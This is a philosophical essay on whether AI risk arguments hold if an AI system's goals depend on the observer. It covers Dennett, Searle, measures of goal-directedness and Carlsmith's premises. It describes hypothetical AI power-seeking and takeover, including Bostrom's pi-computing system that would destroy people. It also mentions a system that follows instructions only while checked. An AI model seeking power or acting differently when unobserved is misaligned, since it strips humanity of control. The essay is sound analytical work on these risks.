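# Whether AI risk arguments survive if goal-directedness is observer-relative

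## What it means to say that a goal depends on the observer

A system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it acts to bring about some outcome. For example, someone who has never seen a chess program's code can still guess many of its moves by assuming that it plays to win. Much of the concern about advanced artificial intelligence starts from the idea that future systems will be goal-directed in this sense and that some will have goals nobody intended. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether "it is trying to win" is a fact about the machine or only a handy way of talking about it. If a machine has a goal only in relation to someone who describes or uses it, then goals are observer-relative, and some arguments about AI risk may lose a premise.

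The best known AI risk argument is the power-seeking argument. Developers are building AI systems that pursue goals, but training does not reliably produce the goals the developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. So a capable enough system with the wrong goal would try to secure those things, and people could permanently lose control of it.

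Suppose that a system has a goal only because an observer chose to describe it that way, and that a second observer could find another goal or none. Then an argument that predicts a machine's behaviour from its goals seems to derive what the machine will do from how somebody chose to describe it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a version of this worry in a comment on jbkjr's 2021 essay about agency, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. He noted that risk arguments are claims about new behaviour, in which a system does something after release that it never did before. Calling the system "goal-directed" doesn't explain the new behaviour if the term only means that treating the system as an agent has predicted it well so far. There would still be no explanation of why the method should keep working in the one situation where it predicts human extinction. Shah thought the argument needed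 further support, such as details of the mechanism, extrapolated trends or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

A common reply is that harm is harm under any description, which is plainly right about harm that has already happened. If a program empties someone's bank account, the victim's loss is the same even if the program only behaved as if it wanted money. jbkjr comes close to this reply in remarking that people care about how a system's behaviour affects the world, not how the system produces it. But the same passage adds that understanding the mechanism looks like the best way to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and in the comments the two writers ended up agreeing that more than the observer's stance is needed. Shah's worry is about a forecast, and whether the forecast survives depends on what "observer-relative" means.

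### Screwdrivers and banknotes

"Observer-relative" is the philosopher John Searle's term. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he distinguishes intrinsic features, which a thing has whatever anybody thinks of it, from observer-relative features, which exist only relative to the people who observe or use it. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. His rough test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any conscious beings. Attitudes are the one exception, because they need minds but are intrinsic to whoever has them. Someone who thinks a piece of paper is money has that thought whether or not anyone else observes them.

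Searle (2006) argues in *Social Ontology* that people can be wrong about observer-relative facts, so these facts are not just matters of opinion. A piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because of people's attitudes, but anyone who denies that it is one is mistaken. Searle also counts it as an observer-relative fact that earthquakes are bad for property values. By that standard harm is observer-relative too, since an outcome is bad only in light of somebody's values, but this does not make earthquakes any safer.

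In his account of Searle, Kroes (*Screwdriver Philosophy*, 2003) explains that a banknote works as money only while people go on accepting it, whereas a screwdriver can turn a screw because of its shape and material, even if calling it a screwdriver depends on people. But Kroes argues that physical capacity cannot settle what a thing is for, since a coin can also turn a screw and Searle agrees that a coin is not a screwdriver. One could appeal to what the designer intended, but Kroes asks why the designer's intention should outrank the user's. The same question arises for an AI system whose developers and customers want different things from it.

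Searle counts all functions as observer-relative. The heart pumps blood intrinsically, but pumping blood is its *function* only because we value survival. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argues that a person doing long division really follows rules, while a machine doing the same calculation only behaves as if it did. Applied to goals, this reasoning would make a person's goal intrinsic to the person and a machine's goal something its users attribute to it.

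### Dennett's Martians

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, one would have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In a typical chess position, this narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones.

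The intentional stance adds a great deal of predictive power with people, animals and chess computers, but none with a lectern. Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to address the worry that the method is too easy to apply. We could ascribe to it the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that we already knew it would, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

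A harder objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, involves Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict all human behaviour particle by particle. We would be to them what thermostats are to engineers, so from their point of view we might seem to have no beliefs or desires. jbkjr takes the story to show that having intentions is "somewhat observer-relative", but Dennett uses it to resist that conclusion. If the Martians watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they would foresee every movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't notice that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

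On Dennett's view, then, observers differ in whether they need the intentional stance. People have no other practical way of predicting one another, but the Martians can do without it. How well the stance predicts when someone uses it is an objective matter and the same for every observer.

Dennett calls his view a milder sort of realism, because he accepts that the intentional stance sometimes gives no definite answer. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and two rival interpretations may predict their behaviour about equally well. He thinks such ties hardly matter in practice for human beings, and he uses a thermostat to explain why. One could say that a thermostat wants the room warmer, but the same device connected to a water tank would control the water level, so nothing in the device itself makes its goal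 about rooms rather than tanks. If it also had an eye that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel, fewer interpretations would fit, although Dennett says that in principle the number never falls to one. His confidence is about human beings, and one would have to check whether it carries over to a particular AI system.

### Three things "observer-relative" can mean

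On the most radical reading, any description is as good as any other. Searle's 1990 lecture gives the standard example. If running a program only requires that some pattern of physical events match the program's formal structure, then the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movement in it will match, and a big enough wall is running every program. If goals were like that, a big enough wall would also have every goal, and predicting that a system will seek power would rule nothing out. Searle himself expects that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations between the program's states, could block this result. His more considered claim is that someone must still assign a computational role to the physical states, and *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) criticises his arguments for that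 claim too. For goals, I think it is enough to answer, as Dennett does about the lectern, that a description that helps to predict is better than one that does not.

On a more moderate reading, goals are like velocity. If a passenger walks forward at one metre per second in a train travelling at thirty, her speed is one metre per second relative to the carriage and thirty-one relative to the track. She has no speed independent of a frame of reference, but once someone picks a frame, her speed is a matter of measurement. For goals, the frame consists of the choices an observer makes before attributing one: where the system ends, which variables to track, which goals to consider and what counts as pursuing them.

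*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) shows how much can depend on the first of these choices. It treats behaviour as goal-directed when many different starting states lead to a few final ones, which amounts to a fall in entropy (roughly, in the number of arrangements the system might be in). Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas who lets molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they end up on the left, so one can say the gas "wants" to shrink. But if the demon is counted as part of the system, its memory holds a record of where the molecules came from, so total entropy stays constant and the behaviour no longer counts as goal-directed. Both results are physically correct for the boundary chosen. Samengo's standard is generous, since any local fall in entropy meets it, but formal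 measures of goal-directedness also require someone to fix a frame before calculating anything.

Samengo adds that if the demon takes weekends off, "the gas wants to shrink" becomes a worse model of the gas. This suggests the last reading, on which a system's goal is whatever goal appears in the description that predicts it best. Dennett takes this view of belief, and it leaves much less up to the observer. The observer still has some choice, because "best" involves a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes formal measures to make this precise. It holds that when a physical system really instantiates a pattern, a short program can translate one into the other. Presumably no short program could translate the states of a wall into WordStar. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares a centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere around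 all the socks he has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but physicists have a use only for the centre of gravity.

These readings have different consequences for the power-seeking argument. If any description is as good as any other, the argument fails, and so does every explanation of people's behaviour by what they want. If goals are relative to a frame, as velocity is, the claim "this system seeks power" is incomplete until someone states the frame. It can then be tested, but people may choose frames that give the answer they expected. If the right description is the one that best predicts behaviour, goals are about as objective as centres of gravity, except where two descriptions predict equally well.

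### Four kinds of fact

Whether a tie undermines a premise depends on what must hold for that premise to be true. Suppose a household mopping robot cleans the kitchen floor, steers the dog into the yard and shuts the door, and the dog goes six hours without water. We can make four kinds of claim about this robot.

| Kind of fact | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The dog went six hours without water. | Look in the yard. |
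| Disposition | Whenever the floor is wet and the dog is indoors, the robot would shut the dog out. | Set up those conditions repeatedly, in other homes too. |
| Internal structure | The software forecasts how dirty each room will get, and the forecast determines what the robot does. | Read the software, or alter the forecast and watch. |
| Single true goal | The robot is really after a clean floor, and not a low reading on its dirt sensor. | See below. |

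Harm is real even if the goal behind it depends on the observer, but this reply only covers harm that has already happened. If a system has not yet done any harm, the argument that it is risky has to rest on its dispositions, which are facts about what it would do under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise.

Two robots with different internal structures could behave identically in every situation. One might plan ahead while the other looks up each move in an enormous list. Dennett, in a passage that jbkjr quotes, says that one can doubt that there is a matching pattern inside people's brains without doubting the pattern in their behaviour. Still, a system's internal structure may be the best evidence of what it would do in conditions that nobody can safely test.

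The claim that a system has a single true goal is the hardest to settle. Suppose the owner tapes over the dirt sensor, the reading drops to zero and the robot stops mopping. We could say that the robot wanted a low reading, or that it wants a clean floor and falsely believes it has one. Both descriptions fit, because the change in the supposed belief makes up for the change in the supposed goal. If the robot also had a camera that showed the dirt, its behaviour may favour one description, but this would just be another test of its dispositions. If two descriptions still fit equally well after someone has established every disposition and every detail of the software, the only remaining question is which goal the robot *really* has, and on Dennett's view that question may have no answer. That is a problem for an argument that needs an answer, but not for one that needs only the dispositions.

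One could object that dispositions also depend on an observer. To say what the robot would do, somebody has to decide what counts as a wet floor, as shutting the dog out and as the same situation happening again. Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on jbkjr's essay, went further and argued that no claim of the form "X is Y" is independent of an observer. If that is right, it applies to doors and dogs as much as to goals, and gives no special reason to doubt arguments about AI. Searle answers that stating a fact takes language, but the fact is distinct from the statement. Another observer may choose other words and so state a different disposition, but this does not affect whether the original claim is true. The wording still needs some care, because "the robot would resist being switched off" already hints at a goal, while "the robot would back away from a hand that reaches for its switch" describes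 only behavior that anyone can test by reaching for the switch.

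## The mouse and the thermostat: how much of a goal the observer supplies

In Samengo's example of the demon and the gas, a goal appears or disappears when the observer moves one boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), who work on reinforcement learning (machine learning from numerical rewards), argue more broadly that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal.

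### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency, largely taken from earlier philosophical work. An agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They use a thermostat as their example and argue that, for each condition, an observer has to make a choice before deciding whether the thermostat meets it.

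Someone could draw the agent's boundary around the box on the wall, or around the box and the boiler together. Abel and colleagues rely on a 2019 proposition by Jiang, who showed that important quantities in reinforcement learning, including which policy is best, can change with the boundary. For example, if a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations, one can count the whole network as part of the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment.

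An observer can also choose what to treat as the source of an action. When the heating comes on, the source could be the thermostat or the resident who set the dial. Kenton and colleagues (2023) devised a method for finding agents in a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables influence which others. They said that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes.

A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it follows the same rule every day. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which changes in behaviour an observer regards as meaningful. Abel and colleagues cite a 1963 paper by Zadeh for this point. They also cite a theorem from their own earlier paper, which shows that every policy counts as adaptive under some choices of meaningful change and as fixed under others.

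The claim about goals has the least support. Abel and colleagues adapt the other three claims from earlier work, but argue for this one themselves. They point out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, much as Dennett did with his lectern. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". To exclude such cases, an observer needs some principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones. As formal support, they cite the result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. No action is then better than another, so whatever the system does is optimal.

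This matters because the general conclusion depends mostly on the claim about goals. The claim about the source of action is only that, in some cases, one choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not. The claim about adaptation covers "many" systems. Only the claims about boundaries and goals cover nearly all systems, and the one about boundaries seems less troubling. The box on the wall and the box plus the boiler are different objects, so they can have different properties without those properties depending on the observer, just as a suitcase weighs more full than empty.

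Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than they establish. Even if an observer has to choose a frame, some frames may be better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible way of choosing, and if some frames give better predictions of a thermostat's behavior, the choice is not arbitrary.

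### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses predictive power to quantify Dennett's intentional stance. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a stated utility function to the extent that one can predict the system's behaviour well by supposing that it is optimising that function.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. There is cheese on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and the mouse sees which and moves one way or the other. The observer picks a decision to explain (which way the mouse moves) and a candidate goal (say, +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it). The next step is to work out how mice with this goal would behave at every level of competence, while assuming as little else about them as possible. For a single decision, this produces a family of policies that differ only in one number,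 β. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, at a large positive β it nearly always gets the cheese, and at a large negative β it nearly always avoids it. The score is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting member of the family over a random guess:

> score = the maximum, over all β, of the average of [ log₂ p(d | s, β) − log₂(1/n) ]
>
> where p(d | s, β) is proportional to exp(β × U(d, s))

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the action the mouse takes in it, *n* is the number of actions available and *U(d, s)* is the expected utility of that action. For a series of decisions, the formula adds up a term for each, and the utility of an action must account for what may happen later.

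Suppose the mouse always goes to the cheese. A policy with a very large β gives probability 1 to everything it does, and log₂ 1 is 0. A random guess gives each move probability ½, and log₂ ½ is −1. The score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average is then 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, which makes the score about 0.28 bits. For a mouse that moves at random, no value of β beats guessing, and the score is 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the first two mice are 0.69 and 0.19.)

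A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for "get cheese", because a large negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They note that anyone who prefers a negative score for consistent failure can add a minus sign.

Now compare "get cheese" with a second candidate, "go right", which gives +1 for ending up on the right and −1 for ending up on the left. As long as the cheese is always on the right, the two goals assign the same utility to the same moves. The formula therefore has identical inputs and gives identical scores, however the mouse behaves. The scores separate only when the cheese is sometimes on the left, as the same formula shows for a mouse that follows the cheese and a mouse that always turns right:

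| Where the cheese is | What the mouse does | Bits for "get cheese" | Bits for "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | Follows the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Always on the right | Always turns right | 1 | 1 |
| On the right 90% of the time | Follows the cheese | 1 | 0.53 |
| On the right 90% of the time | Always turns right | 0.53 | 1 |
| On the right half the time | Follows the cheese | 1 | 0 |
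| On the right half the time | Always turns right | 0 | 1 |

The mice in the top two rows behave identically, so their behaviour gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. But the mice may still differ, because one of them would turn left if the cheese were on the left.

The observer also supplies the list of candidate goals, which can affect which goal scores best. In one of the paper's experiments, MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal area step by step and calculated the optimal policy each time. The policy's score for the reward it was optimal for fell as the area grew, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when it is easy. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score, and that score stayed high. The policy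 always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone. A policy that was optimal for a wide goal thus scored higher for a narrow goal that nobody had specified. This was a toy experiment, but it shows that the best-scoring goal need not be the one used to produce the behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues give other examples of this dependence. If the target includes the system's own actions and the candidates are flexible enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of the candidates will reward whatever the system does. They therefore think there would be little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. If the observer omits the variable that the system is steering, the score will be misleadingly low. They conclude that a score is evidence of goal-directedness, but that a lack of evidence does not show a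 lack of goals.

They also prove that if the mouse's movements can affect its hunger only through the cheese, and the observer tries every possible utility function, the mouse's best score for goals about cheese will be at least as high as its best score for goals about hunger. The measure therefore cannot show that the mouse wants the cheese only because it is hungry.

### The mouse that hates cheese

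Even an observer who knows all of a system's behaviour can't determine its goal from that behaviour alone. The simplest example is the zero reward, which is consistent with all behaviour. The mouse measure handles this case easily, because assigning zero utility to everything predicts no better than random guessing and so always scores 0.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a harder problem. They asked how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, given that people often act against their own interests. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. Their observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so further watching would add nothing. The observer only has to divide that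 policy into a reward function and a planner.

Any reward function whatever will do, they show, if one pairs it with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy regardless. A second construction is more interesting. Take a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce the policy. Define the reversed planner, −*p*, as the one that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Give the reversed planner the reversed reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

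> (−p)(−R) = p(R)

In the maze, the first pair is a mouse that loves cheese and always picks the best action, and a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the action it considers worst. Both walk to the cheese wherever it is, so moving the cheese cannot distinguish them. The same pair appears in the mouse measure, where a positive β with a liking for cheese makes the same predictions as a negative β with a dislike of it.

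Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the cheese-hating mouse, even though most people would call that idea needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the two mice come out about equally simple. The description that people would find reasonable, with a detailed account of human biases, is likely to be longer than a degenerate one in which the planner ignores a reward of zero. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages. They argue that choosing between the pairs requires "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply. They think people must share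 some of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

The forecast is the same for both mice, because they do the same thing in every maze.

The difference does matter to anyone who wants to help the mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if an assistant knows nothing about the true reward function, then whatever it does, its shortfall on some possible reward function will be at least half of the worst possible shortfall. The difference would also matter if someone improved the planner and left the reward alone, because the cheese-hating mouse would then start to run away from the cheese. So the idea that a more capable version of a system will pursue the same goal more effectively assumes a particular division between planner and reward. The current version's behaviour cannot justify that division, although building the improved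 version and watching it would provide some evidence.

### Missing cheese, cream cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the mouse example to argue against the people who measured its goal-directedness. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

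Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese there, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. They object that the definition is too permissive, since any behaviour is optimal for a goal that is out of reach. However, MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in such a maze, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. This is an odd reading, because a score of zero means only that the maze provides no evidence. Still, the measure has a real limit, since a mouse that is searching hard and a mouse that has no interest in cheese both score zero in the empty maze. An observer would have to add cheese to tell them apart.

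In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict now depends on what "affecting" the utility function means. But if the goal is only to end up in the black hole, both moves have the same utility and the formula again gives zero.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Would it settle for cream cheese, or for the right to eat the cheese tomorrow? One can add a condition to any description of a goal and ask which of the two versions the system is pursuing. An experimenter can test some of these differences by changing the cheese, but the list of possible conditions never ends. Many of them won't matter. Someone who wants to protect a larder needs to know whether the mouse will come back, but not whether it would accept cream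 cheese. For an AI system, though, the difference between "follow instructions" and "follow instructions while someone is checking" matters a great deal, even though it is also only one condition.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and watch the other. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on how the other decides, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the measure doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways around the loop, but the observer must then assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

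This is a serious practical limit because real AI systems deal with people and with one another. But it is mostly a limit on calculation, and a calculation too long for anyone to finish still has the same answer for everyone who attempts it. Only the assumption about cooperation adds to what the observer supplies, and one could test that assumption by watching what the mice do when one of them finds the cheese.

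Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. But they would prefer to put AI agents into realistic simulations and observe how the agents behave under different conditions, without first deciding what they want. This is a way to find out the agents' dispositions, one of the four kinds of fact.

### Three replies

One reply is that scores, like velocities, are objective once someone has chosen the frame. In response to the worry that goals are mere interpretation, *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, points out that the MacDermott measure makes the interpretation explicit. Two observers who agree on the maze, the variables, the utility function and the mouse's policy will both get 0.28 bits. But the paper acknowledges that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, not that the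 objective is the agent's own.

Another reply is that observers may end up choosing the same frame. In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares this to the evolution of crabs. Several unrelated lineages of animals have evolved into crabs, and their differences are easier to explain than their similarity. Likewise, Wentworth accepts that agency is subjective, in the sense that different people treat different things as agents at different times, but people still agree to a remarkable extent ("Humans yes, rocks no"). He suspects that this kind of agreement usually arises because the world contains some structure that is worth recognising whatever one's purposes.

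Wentworth adds that convergence is largely an empirical question, and that there may be little of it on some topics, with "consciousness" a likely case and "human values" a plausible one. His examples of agreement concern whether something is an agent at all. People could agree that the mouse is an agent and still disagree about whether it wants cheese or a full stomach. Risk arguments usually depend on some claim about which goal a system has.

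The agreement also has more than one possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann would expect people to agree because they share assumptions about what counts as rational. Samengo argues that brains evolved to attribute intentions because it is an efficient way to make predictions, and thinks these attributions depend on both the observer and the world. If shared assumptions explain much of the agreement, it is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a dog, because people formed those assumptions by dealing with humans and animals.

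A third group of researchers would look inside the system. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject the view of Abel and colleagues because it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. That is an unwelcome consequence, but it does not show that the view is false.

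Their alternative sorts systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory, but it combines past and present by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes in response to what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are.

They illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage previously applied to it), and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. When they plotted output against input for a regular signal, the thermostat's output depended only on its current input and switch setting, the ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, and the self-adjusting one traced a loop that gradually drifted. These differences are measurable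 and do not depend on anyone's opinion about what the devices want.

The classification still depends on the observer's choice of frame, however. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which is another name for on/off control, under Class II. The thermostat in their simulation switches in a preset rhythm regardless of its input, so it is a poor model of a device that responds to temperature. More importantly, the equations that govern the self-adjusting memristor never change. If an observer counts the memristor's sensitivity as part of its memory, the device follows a single fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Abel and colleagues described the same choice when they asked whether a thermostat adapts.

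*A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that a living thing is goal-directed in a minimal sense because its organisation tends to preserve the conditions for its own survival, whereas an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance. This distinction resembles Searle's division between people and machines, and it would make an organism's goals independent of any observer. But a thermostat turns on the heating at the same temperature whether or not the goal is its own.

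### Which reading the results support

These results suggest that some descriptions are better than others. When the cheese is on the left half of the time, a mouse that follows it scores 1 bit for "get cheese" and 0 bits for "go right". An observer who prefers the second description cannot change those scores without changing what is measured.

Scores for particular goals fit the comparison with velocity much better, but physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has a general rule for converting a score for one goal into a score for another. Someone who knows a mouse's score for "get cheese" still has to go back to its behaviour to find its score for "go right". People who score the mouse against different goals may therefore find it hard to tell whether they disagree about it.

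The results only partly support the idea that a system's goal is whichever goal appears in the description that best predicts its behavior. The idea works when an experiment can distinguish between the candidate descriptions. It can't settle whether the mouse loves cheese or hates it, because those two descriptions always predict equally well. Dennett expected a few such ties, and this one doesn't affect predictions of what the mouse will do.

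The tie between "get cheese" and "go right" is more dangerous, because it lasts only as long as the cheese stays on the right. An observer who has only seen cheese on the right doesn't know what the mouse would do if the cheese were on the left. Shah's worry about forecasts applies to AI systems for the same reason. A system's behaviour in training may fit several goals that predict different behaviour once conditions change.

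## The power-seeking argument, premise by premise

Defenders of the power-seeking argument have a possible answer to this problem. Suppose ten goals fit a system's behaviour in training, and nobody can tell which will predict its behaviour after release. If more computing power would help with nine of the ten, an observer who doesn't know which goal the system has might still forecast that it will try to get more.

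This idea is known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote about "basic AI drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom argued that a few things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives Bostrom's list as survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

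Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He imagined a superintelligent system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, but it would destroy them as soon as it expected that doing so would produce more.

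Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis and adds a third that the risk argument needs:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

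Goal Realization is about goals and the world, so it could be true even if no machine ever had a goal, just as a ladder helps with reaching a high shelf whether or not anyone wants to reach it. Goal Pursuit is about what systems would do, so it depends on facts about their dispositions. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on facts about how far they would go in pursuing a goal.

### Useful compared with what?

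Carlsmith thinks power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", because he uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many agents with many objectives. That makes Goal Realization close to trivial. The empirical question is which things count as power, and he thinks money, energy, computing power and social influence all do.

However, Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument relies on the idea of an action "promoting" a goal, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to define. The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves out the baseline for comparison.

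One could compare the chance of success after an action with the chance after doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything at all. Doing nothing helps Artie get the job, but this definition can't count it as helping, because it would be compared with itself. One could instead compare Artie's chances before and after the action. Suppose Artie later has a 95% chance of tenure by publishing regularly, 75% by publishing sporadically and 0.1% by never publishing. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so the overall chance before any decision is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so on this definition it works against getting tenure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

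Sharadin's solution is to state the alternative each time. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure if the alternative is never publishing, but not if the alternative is publishing regularly. This poses a problem for the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. If the alternative is to acquire nothing, the claim is plausible, but it applies only to a system with just those two options. If the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, the claim would be alarming, but Sharadin thinks it's false for many goals, such as getting a stick of gum, which is as likely with one dollar as with a million.

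Sharadin also considers a definition on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. This does not help Bostrom's argument either, because giving the gum-buyer an extra dollar does not make the world more like one in which the gum has been bought.

This gives the observer a further choice when people talk about promotion without naming an alternative. Sharadin says that the conversation then determines the alternative, so one speaker can truly say that more money promotes a goal while another truly denies it. But a system's options don't depend on what anyone is comparing, so a forecaster has to consider all of them, including the moderate ones that a speaker might leave out. The observer still decides how finely to divide the options, since "moderate" and "extreme" each cover a range, but that is the same sort of choice as deciding which variables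 to track.

Defenders can reply that Bostrom had open-ended goals in mind, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more computers are always useful. Sharadin answers that someone would have to show that superintelligent systems are likely to have such goals. He adds that having vast resources is different from trying to get them, which is difficult and can go badly wrong. For example, he would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

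A defender could also argue that even a modest goal can give an agent reason to seek more resources. Suppose a dollar gives someone a 99.9% chance of getting the gum, and a larger budget would raise that to 99.99% by covering a possible price increase. An agent that wanted the highest possible chance of gum would want the larger budget, as long as getting it carried very little risk. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose 2020 analysis Carlsmith describes as probably the most similar to his own, doubts that agents have to treat their goals this way. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure that at least one arrives, but most people order one. The description "wants a coffee" fits both kinds of customer, even though only the first orders extra. Which kind a system resembles is a fact about its dispositions that Goal Realization doesn't cover.

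### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. And those models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. He claims that, by 2070, six things will be true, each of them conditional on the ones before:

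| Premise | Kind of fact it needs |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | Dispositions, if "planning" means behaving as a planner would |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Facts about people and markets, and about what the systems can do |
| It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would do so, because of problems with their objectives, but still look attractive to deploy. | Dispositions, and a cause in the system's objectives |
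| Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power for that reason, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage. | Dispositions and outcomes, and the same cause |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Outcomes |
| That will be an existential catastrophe. | An outcome and a judgement of its value |

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5%. A year later he had raised it to more than 10%.

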